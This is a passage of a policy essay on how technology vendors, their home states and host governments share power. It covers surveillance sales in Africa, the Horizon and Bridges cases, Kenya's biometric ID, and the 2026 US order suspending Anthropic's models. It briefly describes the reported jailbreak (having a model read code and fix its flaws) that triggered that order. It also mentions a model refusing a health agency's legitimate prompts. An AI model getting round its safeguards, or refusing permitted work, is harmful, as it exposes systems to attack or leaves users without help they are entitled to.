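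Western and Israeli companies have often supplied the more intrusive tools. DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) reports that Ethiopia acquired spyware from the British-based Gamma Group, and allegedly from Italy's Hacking Team, to use against an opposition group. It also reports traces of Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, in several African countries. An American private equity firm had owned a majority of NSO until earlier that year. In Uganda, the police had put Anglo-German spyware into the Wi-Fi networks of Kampala hotels years before anyone asked Huawei's technicians for help.

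Companies from democracies have sold similar governments the means to do similar things, which suggests that Chinese political values were not the main cause. The buyer's wishes and the vendor's interest in a sale explain both these sales and those by Chinese companies. Chinese companies are still distinctive because they can offer the whole package, including a loan and staff who stay.

### A vendor and a state that agree

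These surveillance systems fit quite well with what the menu auction predicts when citizens can't bid. More cameras mean more revenue for the vendor and more reach for the security services, so neither has to pay the other much to agree. Parkinson and colleagues report no extra payment for the two days that Huawei's technicians spent on Bobi Wine's messages. A vendor that hopes to keep a $126 million customer has reason to help without one.

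Where somebody used the technology against particular people, the targets were the host government's opponents, and the Journal found no spying for Beijing. This is evidence against the rival prediction that the vendor's home state gets its way at the host government's expense. China certainly benefited from the loans and Ecuador's oil. It seems to have gained mainly through this kind of trade and debt, without needing to direct what the cameras looked at.

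Vendors and host states do have conflicts, mostly over price and performance. Kenya may have paid for a fall in crime that it didn't get, and Konza, a new Kenyan city that was also to have Huawei-backed surveillance cameras, ran years late. Sales continue despite such problems, possibly because governments that wanted political control might not care that crime stayed the same. Officials might also believe the vendor's figures, or want to be seen acting after a terrorist attack. Spending records don't show which of these reasons applied, and the reasons may differ between countries such as Mauritius and Uganda.

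The model's assumption that citizens have no bid is a little too strong. In Uganda, opposition lawmakers questioned the Huawei deal in parliament, and people elsewhere have gone to court. Citizens can also remove the ruler. Algerians forced out President Abdelaziz Bouteflika in April 2019, less than two years after Ugandan officers had visited Algiers to see its surveillance system, and Zambians voted out the president whose office had pursued the bloggers. Both countries still appear in the 2026 study. Their citizens replaced the person in charge of the system, but the next government inherited the cameras, the debt and the vendor's service contract.

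Some citizens also want the cameras. A shopkeeper near Westgate may reasonably accept being filmed in return for protection from attacks, though the study of 11 countries didn't measure how many people feel that way. Their preference supports a system that catches attackers, but it gives the police no reason to read an opposition politician's messages. A government that wanted only to catch attackers could have set legal limits on reading messages before buying the system.

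The US government now wants to counter Huawei's expansion in Africa, according to TechCentral's *US in move to counter Huawei in Africa* (2026). By Dixit and colleagues' reasoning, a second serious bidder should get host governments a lower price and perhaps easier loans. Competition would help the people on the watch list only if the new vendor, or the state behind it, refused to sell some of what the security services asked for.

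## What happens to people when neither vendor nor state can explain an error?

The security services in Kampala and Quito got roughly what they wanted from their systems, but public systems also produce results that nobody wanted, such as an account that shows money missing when none is. The person blamed then needs an explanation, and the records that could provide one may belong to the vendor or may not exist.

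### Missing money at the Post Office

Horizon is accounting software, not AI, but no other case is as fully documented. Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced it in its branches from 1999, and the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied and supported it through a British subsidiary. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and their contracts required them to repay losses caused by their own carelessness or error. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded the money, and it often prosecuted the sub-postmaster without involving the public prosecutor.

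Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports about 1,000 convictions between 1999 and 2015, while City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, of whom 50 to 60 were not convicted.

Fujitsu's engineers knew that Horizon made mistakes. In 2006, one of them wrote that a particular fault had been around for years and affected a number of sites most weeks. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed another fault, which had corrupted the accounts of about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that news of it could damage branches' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases about its figures. Lawyers for Seema Misra, a pregnant sub-postmaster, had not heard of the fault when a jury convicted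 her of stealing £74,000 that October.

Fujitsu could also change a branch's accounts from its own offices. The High Court found in 2019 that, in the version of Horizon used until 2010, Fujitsu's staff could add, edit or delete transactions without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office was still publicly denying in 2015 that anyone could do this. Remote access matters even if engineers rarely used it, because the case against a sub-postmaster usually assumed that only people in the branch could have changed its accounts.

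The Post Office wanted its money back and needed people to trust its accounts, while Fujitsu wanted to keep a very large contract. Jones (2025), in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*, quotes the main finding on what the Post Office knew, made by Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry. Williams was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the older version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction" that its data were accurate.

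### How courts came to trust the computer

Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule because it was burdensome even when nobody doubted the machine. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine is working unless there is evidence that it isn't.

In principle, a defendant only has to raise a real doubt about the computer's reliability, and the prosecution must then prove that it was reliable. But the evidence that could raise that doubt was in Fujitsu's fault records and transaction logs. She couldn't identify a fault without those records, and a court might see no reason to order their disclosure until she had identified one. Fujitsu did not prosecute sub-postmasters itself, as BTW Media's *Fujitsu, Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out,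 but it controlled technical evidence that the prosecutions depended on.

In 2021, appeal judges quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. It had treated a shortfall shown on screen as a real loss and left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred.

The presumption also directs attention to whether the computer works in general, which is the wrong question. If 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month and the software gets 999 in every 1,000 balances right, it still gets 144 wrong each year. Investigators look mainly at branches with shortfalls, so they will find these errors far more often than the overall error rate suggests. The government began reviewing the presumption in January 2025.

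### What it took to get the records, and the money

555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together, and their case made Fujitsu's log of known errors public. They settled in 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal and funding costs.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry started in September 2020 without legal powers. It became a statutory inquiry in June 2021, which allowed its chair, Wyn Williams, to compel people to give evidence and hand over documents. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. According to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), Williams called the ordeal "disastrous" and described people who died before receiving any compensation. He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. In July 2026, he was still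 completing the other five volumes, so the inquiry had not yet reached its final conclusions about Fujitsu's share of the blame.

Most of the convicted sub-postmasters had to wait until 2024, when Parliament passed a law to exonerate them after a television drama about their campaign caused public outrage, as Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report* recounts. The law didn't settle every case. The benefits department had separately prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports complaints that the department is slow to review those cases.

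The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) addresses Williams's recommendation that claimants should get what a civil court would award them. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* put the total paid at over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, an average of about £130,000 each. By June 2026, the total had reached about £1.63 billion, according to government figures that BTW Media cites.

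Taxpayers have paid most of this cost. Fujitsu (2025) apologised for its role and said it was discussing a contribution with the government. Almost a year later, a parliamentary committee was still urging the company to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that the police are also investigating Fujitsu, and that Lee Castleton, a former sub-postmaster, is suing the company and the Post Office for millions of pounds.

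### Face recognition and a trade secret

The Post Office had evidence of errors and kept quiet about it. South Wales Police didn't know whether its face recognition software was biased, because it had never properly checked.

The force used the software, made by the Japanese company NEC, on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. The software compared the faces of people passing cameras at public events with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, and an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the system scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who were not on the list. One of those faces was probably that of Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, who took the force to court.

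British public bodies have a legal duty to consider whether a policy might discriminate. Bridges argued that the force had neglected this duty, since face recognition can make more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities if the training photographs include too few of them. His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that nobody could tell whether NEC's software had this problem without knowing what was in its training data.

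The Court of Appeal's full judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), includes NEC's answer. A manager from an NEC subsidiary said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. But he wouldn't release its exact makeup, scale or sources, which he called commercially sensitive. The police obtained even this statement only because Bridges had sued.

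NEC may have had a good reason for secrecy, since a rival could benefit from knowing how it had built an expensive collection of faces. The judges agreed that its refusal "may be understandable". But they held that the police had a duty, which they couldn't delegate, to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The force had neither tested the software for bias nor asked anyone independent to do so. If the judges had accepted NEC's secrecy as an excuse, any public body could have escaped the duty by choosing a secretive supplier.

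The police also pointed out that an officer checked every match. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, especially when they identify strangers, and that checking individual matches wouldn't show the force whether the software was biased.

An officer of the force had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Alerts for women were false 82 percent of the time, against 66 percent for men. Many of the false alerts for women involved two women on the watchlist whose features matched many other faces. The officer saw no racial bias, because 98.5 percent of the false alerts concerned white people.

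That percentage means little unless we know how many people of each race walked past the cameras. Suppose 100,000 people did, and the false alerts concerned 205 white people and 3 others. If 500 people in the crowd weren't white, those people were about three times as likely as white people to trigger a false alert, but if 5,000 weren't white, they were less than a third as likely. Nobody could find out which was closer, because the system deleted unmatched faces almost immediately to protect people's privacy.

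A buyer can get around this problem, and the vendor's secrecy, by testing the software on volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory did this in 2023 with a later version of NEC's software. It found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the stricter settings, but more false alerts for Black people when the match threshold was low. The police could therefore measure whether the software was biased, even though NEC's secrecy made it hard to explain why it might be. They would have to repeat the test regularly, since NEC typically releases a new version every year.

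Bridges won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. He did not win on every point, because the judges considered the effect on him minor compared with the potential benefits. They also noted that there was no clear evidence of actual bias.

### Who loses when nobody knows?

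Courts elsewhere have ruled against governments when it was unclear whether their tools were biased. *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) compares Bridges with two such cases. In Canada, an Indigenous prisoner challenged psychological tests that researchers had developed and validated mainly on non-Indigenous people. He couldn't prove that the tests misjudged him, but the Supreme Court held that there was enough reason for doubt and that the government should have investigated. In the Netherlands, the government refused to disclose how SyRI, its system for detecting benefit fraud, worked. The court couldn't tell whether SyRI discriminated, and counted that uncertainty against the government.

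At a sub-postmaster's trial in 2005, by contrast, nobody in the courtroom could say why Horizon showed a shortfall, and the court counted that uncertainty against her. She was accused of a crime, so one would expect her to get more benefit of the doubt than a campaigner seeking a declaration.

The newer approach has limits. In all three of Maxwell and Tomlinson's cases, the person suing could point to a credible general risk. They note that it is less clear what a court would require if an algorithm were novel and nobody had yet found bias in similar systems. This could be a serious gap for AI, because a vendor may replace a model before researchers have studied it.

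### Kenya's identity scheme

In 2019, Kenya's government began collecting biometric data for a national register called Huduma Namba ("service number"). At least 37 million people registered, according to Biometric Update's *‘Prone to hacking’*. The French company IDEMIA supplied the equipment that captured their data, as Biometric Update's *NGOs sue Idemia for failing to consider human rights risks* reports.

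The Nubian Rights Forum and two other human rights bodies challenged the scheme. Kenya's Nubians have long had trouble getting identity cards, and people needed existing papers to register for it. The Forum also complained that there was no public record of how the government had procured the system.

Its expert, Anand Venkatanarayanan, explained why a fingerprint system can't avoid mistakes. The software compares points on two prints and declares a match if enough agree. If it requires nearly all to agree, a person whose fingerprints have changed with age may be able to register twice. If it requires fewer, it will mistake some new applicants for people already on the register and reject them. If this happened to one in 1,000 of 37 million people, 37,000 would have to convince an official that the machine was wrong.

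In *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the High Court of Kenya ruled partly for the challengers. It struck down the provisions for collecting DNA and location coordinates, and allowed the rest of the scheme to continue only after the government had enacted proper rules for it. The court accepted that people without papers or with poor fingerprints might be shut out of public services, and asked for rules on this too, but it did not think the risk was enough to make the scheme unconstitutional.

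The discrimination claim failed for lack of evidence. One witness, a former policeman of Nubian descent, said the registry couldn't find his fingerprints when he tried to replace a lost identity card. The judges found him unreliable, partly because he had waited 46 years to apply. They may have been right about him, but that doesn't explain why the registry had no fingerprints for a man who had once held a card.

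The complaint about secrecy also failed. The judges held that the government had no duty to disclose anything yet, because the challengers had never filed a formal request for information. A claimant in Kenya therefore had to know which documents to request before she could challenge the government for withholding them.

Kenya's government announced the Huduma Namba cards in November 2020 without assessing the risks to people's data. In the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), a judge quashed the rollout and ordered the government to assess those risks first. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reports that an appeal court later refused to suspend that order. Biometric Update's *Advocates pick privacy, inclusion holds in Kenya’s Maisha Namba digital ID system* describes a hearing where experts raised the same concerns about privacy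 and exclusion in the successor scheme.

IDEMIA was not a party to the Kenyan cases, but it could be challenged in France, where a 2017 law requires large companies to plan for the human rights risks of their business. In July 2022, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the Nubian Rights Forum and a European group, Data Rights, asked a Paris court to order IDEMIA to improve its plan. They alleged that the company had sold its equipment to Kenya without proper checks. IDEMIA disputed the claim, and the two sides settled after mediation.

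IDEMIA agreed to expand its safeguards for digital identity systems, but the parties did not agree on key provisions about exclusion, according to the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements in settlement*. The Commission, which had helped to bring the case, called the result "still far from what we hoped for". Kenyans had used the law of the vendor's home state to get a foreign company to negotiate, which few of the people in the previous section could have done, but they did not get an explanation of how the system might wrongly reject someone.

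### Secrets, and facts that nobody had collected

| System | Who had the missing information? | Who bore the cost of errors? | What forced disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fujitsu and, in part, the Post Office | Sub-postmasters, then taxpayers | A group lawsuit and a statutory inquiry |
| Face recognition in Wales | NEC had the training data, but nobody had error rates for each group | Anyone the police wrongly stopped | A lawsuit, which produced assurances but no data |
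| Huduma Namba | Nobody had assessed the risks before the rollout | People whom the register shut out | A court order to carry out an assessment |

A right to see documents would have helped the sub-postmasters enormously, because the documents existed. It would have done much less in Cardiff or Nairobi, where the most useful facts were ones that nobody had collected. There, someone had to order the state to go and find out. (The contract terms that could require vendors to help are a separate matter.)

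People also needed organised support to get any result. The sub-postmasters had a campaign and outside funders, Bridges had support from the campaign group Liberty, and the Kenyans had support from several human rights organisations. A sub-postmaster acting alone over a £5,000 shortfall had little choice but to pay.

### Defects that nobody had a reason to find

Horizon's bugs were ordinary defects that served neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office. But that doesn't explain why they went on ruining people for so long.

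Suppose a branch shows a £5,000 shortfall, there is a one-in-five chance that the software caused it, and an investigation costs £2,000. If the sub-postmaster has to pay unless she can prove a fault, the Post Office collects £5,000 without investigating. If it investigates, it can expect to collect £4,000 and has to spend £2,000, which leaves it £3,000 worse off. If the Post Office instead has to prove the loss before it can collect, it gets nothing unless it investigates, and investigating earns it £2,000 on average after costs. The change gives it a financial reason to look for bugs, even if it cares no more about sub-postmasters than before.

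The contract with Fujitsu made the problem worse. It allowed the Post Office a limited number of data requests each year, and Fujitsu charged for any more, so even the Post Office, as prosecutor, had to pay for evidence that might weaken its own case.

This was a failure of what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment. It lay in the arrangement around the software, because the Post Office and Fujitsu didn't suffer the consequences of the errors. The failure became more deliberate once staff knew about particular faults and worried that disclosing them would affect court cases, because they were then choosing whose interests to protect.

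In South Wales, by contrast, nobody proved that the software had a defect or that the police wanted a biased system. The failure concerned information, which LaCroix treats as a separate axis. The police would have had to run the same tests whether or not the software turned out to be fair.

Huduma Namba combined a technical limit with a political choice. Every fingerprint system fails to read some people's fingers, and a government can decide what happens to those people. The system also required existing papers by design, and that requirement worked as intended. A better scanner might help a labourer whose fingertips have worn smooth, but it wouldn't help someone who can't get the papers.

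## Who can withdraw or restrict a system, and on whose orders?

French law gave Kenyan campaigners a way to put pressure on IDEMIA. The law of a vendor's home state can also cut people off from a system they depend on, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Vendors sometimes withdraw systems on their own judgement too, and outsiders can't always tell whether the law required a withdrawal or the vendor chose it.

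### What a vendor can reach

A vendor's power over a system after the sale depends mainly on whose machines it runs on.

| Where the system runs | What the vendor can do | How home-state law reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's servers (a hosted model) | Refuse requests, replace the model, close accounts | One order to the vendor can cut off users everywhere |
| A rented cloud that holds the buyer's software and data | Suspend storage, computing or single accounts | Sanctions, and court orders to hand over data |
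| The buyer's own machines | Withhold new versions and support, or sue over misuse | Export controls before delivery, but little afterwards |

A ministry that uses a hosted model sends every request to the vendor, which can stop answering at any time. Moving the servers into the host state doesn't change this if the vendor still runs them. In a rented cloud, the vendor may be unable to read the ministry's files but can still lock the ministry out of them.

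A delivered copy is much harder to withdraw. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for American national security agencies. Once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what officials ask it. Anthropic can't push an update either, because changing the model means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. The company's usage policy forbids some uses, but only as a term in a contract. (A buyer's own copy is less secure if the software needs a licence key that expires.)

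Restrictions can also be accidental. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic arranged suitable access. A foreign health ministry could face the same refusals and would have to ask a company abroad to lift them.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 had more safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available to selected organisations. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, though its older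 models stayed available.

The government was worried that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could help hostile users with cyberattacks. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior White House official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

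Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes nearly all of this. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

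Nobody outside the dispute could check which side was right about the danger. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Their request supports Anthropic's view, but many people in their profession use such models and wanted them back.

Governments that had nothing to do with the jailbreak also lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that government users in allied countries were cut off without warning or contractual remedy. Many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals had lost Fable 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House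 imposes limits* (2026) reports that even parts of the US National Security Agency lost Mythos 5.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access first to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

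European politicians described the episode as a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis argues that it was probably a response to a security problem and shouldn't be read as a deliberate move against Europe. The facts mostly support him, since the order named no country and gave Washington no obvious advantage over its allies. But a hospital that loses a model is harmed just as much whether or not anyone targeted it. The order also showed foreign governments that Washington could deliberately use the same power against them.

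### Does using a model count as exporting it?

American export controls cover goods, software and technical information sent abroad or given to a foreigner inside the country. Nobody had enforced them against access to a running model before. Rozenshtein thinks they fit a model's weights best. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the vendor's servers, so a control on weights would keep Anthropic's foreign engineers from accessing them without keeping foreign ministries from using the model. The controls might also cover some of a model's answers, if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item.

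Access in general is the hardest to fit under existing export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner.

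Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a hosted model with compiled software. The export rules don't count giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, so access is almost as good as having the technology.

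An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so a court may never settle the question. Anthropic had already complied on the evening it received the letter, long before a judge could have reviewed it. For a foreign ministry, the home state's ability to make a vendor act immediately matters more than any later court ruling.

### What Washington got in return

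According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent those two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test new models before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. These arrangements may well make the models safer for everyone, but they also give the home state a regular say before release. Foreign governments that use the same models got nothing comparable.

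In September, by contrast, when no export order was in force, Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without the usual British pre-release tests. The European Union's cybersecurity agency didn't have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

OpenAI restricted a model without receiving any such order. Sobhan (2026) reports for DW, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, that Washington asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Mayer Brown quotes an announcement of 26 June that fits this account but doesn't name the developer. The developer said it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and expected a wider release within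 weeks.

An executive order of 2 June had made such cooperation voluntary. Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026), asks how voluntary it is, given what happened to Anthropic ten days later. Foreign customers had to wait, whether OpenAI shared the government's concerns or wanted to avoid a similar letter.

### The prosecutor's email

Sanctions can cut off services more easily than export controls can, because they can forbid American companies from having any dealings with a named person. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

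Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but also that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if the court kept its contract and one man lost his account. The statements don't establish whether Microsoft cut him off or the court did so to protect everyone else's service. If the court did it, the sanctions made an international institution restrict its own prosecutor without Washington or Microsoft having to disconnect him.

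A few weeks before that report, Microsoft had promised to bring a legal challenge against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise offers some protection against an order to shut down a whole ministry, but much less when the law names one person and breaking it could be a crime. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

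### Microsoft, Nimbus and the right to refuse

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

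No government had ordered this, though journalists and protesting employees had pushed for it. Microsoft said it based its decision on its own business records, without reading the customer's files. That was good for privacy, but the company might have learned nothing if reporters hadn't told it where to look. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the data centre within days of the first article and planned to put them in Amazon's cloud. The refusal inconvenienced the unit and may have reduced its capability, but it probably didn't do much for the people on the recordings.

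Israel had tried to rule out such refusals in another contract. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025, citing leaked finance ministry documents, the Guardian and its partners reported that neither company may suspend Israel's access, even if it finds that Israel has broken its terms of service. They also reported that if a foreign court obtained Israeli data and forbade the company to say so, the company would secretly alert Israel by sending it a small payment whose amount matched the telephone code of the court's country. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, and Google has said elsewhere that ministries using its cloud must follow its terms.

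If the reported terms are accurate, they protect Israel well against a company changing its mind, but less well against the US government, since no contract excuses an American company from obeying an American order. A large buyer with several bidders can ask for terms like these, but a small state with one willing vendor would have trouble getting them.

### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's army soon after Russia's invasion in 2022. That September, Ukraine wanted to use it to guide explosive sea drones to the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink coverage there had never been on, and Musk refused an urgent request to enable it, fearing that SpaceX would become complicit in a major escalation of the war. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had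 ordered the coverage switched off, but later corrected this.

Musk later added that American sanctions on Crimea had prevented SpaceX from offering service there, and that he would have switched it on if the president had told him to. His two explanations attribute the refusal both to his own judgement and to American law, and the Ukrainians had no way of knowing whose decision they needed to change.

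Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Its sources said Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown in late September 2022 that covered parts of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing, and that soldiers suddenly lost contact with their drones and artillery. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In 2023, the Pentagon began to pay for some of Ukraine's Starlink service under its own contract, which shifted some of Ukraine's dependence from Musk's judgement to Washington's.

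### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A vendor's home state can also be its customer, and the vendor can refuse its demands, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about citizens.

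On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress had created with sabotage by adversaries in mind, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the president and the people should decide such things, not "unelected tech executives".

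Hegseth's department then issued designations under two different laws, and the courts reached different results.

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under a defence procurement law. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it due process, and had acted arbitrarily and outside the statute. She ruled against Anthropic on a separate claim about the president's powers, and on claims against some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.
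- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected Anthropic's challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that Act or the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

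The second designation therefore stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon had first justified the label by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found that the company had no means of doing so, and the government backed away from the claim. But the worry was reasonable for a model that a vendor hosts. On 5 June, the president told the national security agencies in a memorandum to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system they depend on. A week later, as Just Security points out, the same government made Anthropic disable or degrade a system that US allies depended on.

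### Protecting citizens or overruling voters?

Hegseth's objection would carry weight in any democracy, because voters can remove a president, while a company's customers and shareholders can only change its incentives. Writing for a think tank close to Trump's movement, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the court paid too little attention to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

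The objection is weaker when the people at risk have no vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote out the Israeli government that recorded their calls, so it has no mandate from them. Americans under mass surveillance can vote, but they may not know enough about it to object. In the Sevastopol case, Musk refused a request from Ukraine's government, which answered to the people with the most to lose from his refusal. He could say that a nuclear escalation would have harmed millions of others. That harm would matter, but he decided on his own, during a battle and without a published rule.

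It also matters whether the vendor sets a condition before the sale or intervenes afterwards. Anthropic's two bans were in its terms throughout, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A buyer that knows the terms can plan around them. The Pentagon's best contrary evidence is a declaration by one of its officials, Emil Michael, who said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call in real time to request an exception. Whether a limit applied would then depend on the person who took the call, rather than on terms the military knew in advance.

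A vendor that refuses service has the most power to override a government when there is no other supplier, as with Starlink in 2022. If the government can buy from another vendor, the refusal does little to protect citizens. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Unit 8200 reportedly considered Amazon as a replacement supplier. A vendor acting alone can therefore protect citizens reliably only when it has no competitors, which is also when its power over elected governments is most worrying. A law that bound every vendor would avoid this problem, but the vendors' home state would have to be willing to pass it.

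### Threats that nobody carries out

A home state or a vendor can get its way without withdrawing a system if the host state fears that it might. Suppose a tax on foreign technology companies would be worth 10 to a host state, and the harm from losing the model that its tax offices and hospitals use would be 100 on the same scale. The state will drop the tax if it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the tax would lead to a cut-off. Nobody has to make an explicit threat, so the records would show only that the government changed its mind. If the state had a substitute that reduced the harm to 20, it would drop the tax only if it thought the chance of a cut-off was above one in two.

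This is the mechanism in Antràs and Padró i Miquel's model, where the foreign government gains influence from what it could do, without spending anything. The threat may not be deliberate. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk called the report false. Ukraine signed a deal on 30 April with its service intact, but it had many other reasons to sign, so nobody can say how much the possible loss of Starlink affected its decision.

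Threats hurt the state that makes them, because dependent countries start looking for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis after that. Europe and China each built their own system and Russia restored its old one. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars, largely because they might one day lose access to GPS.

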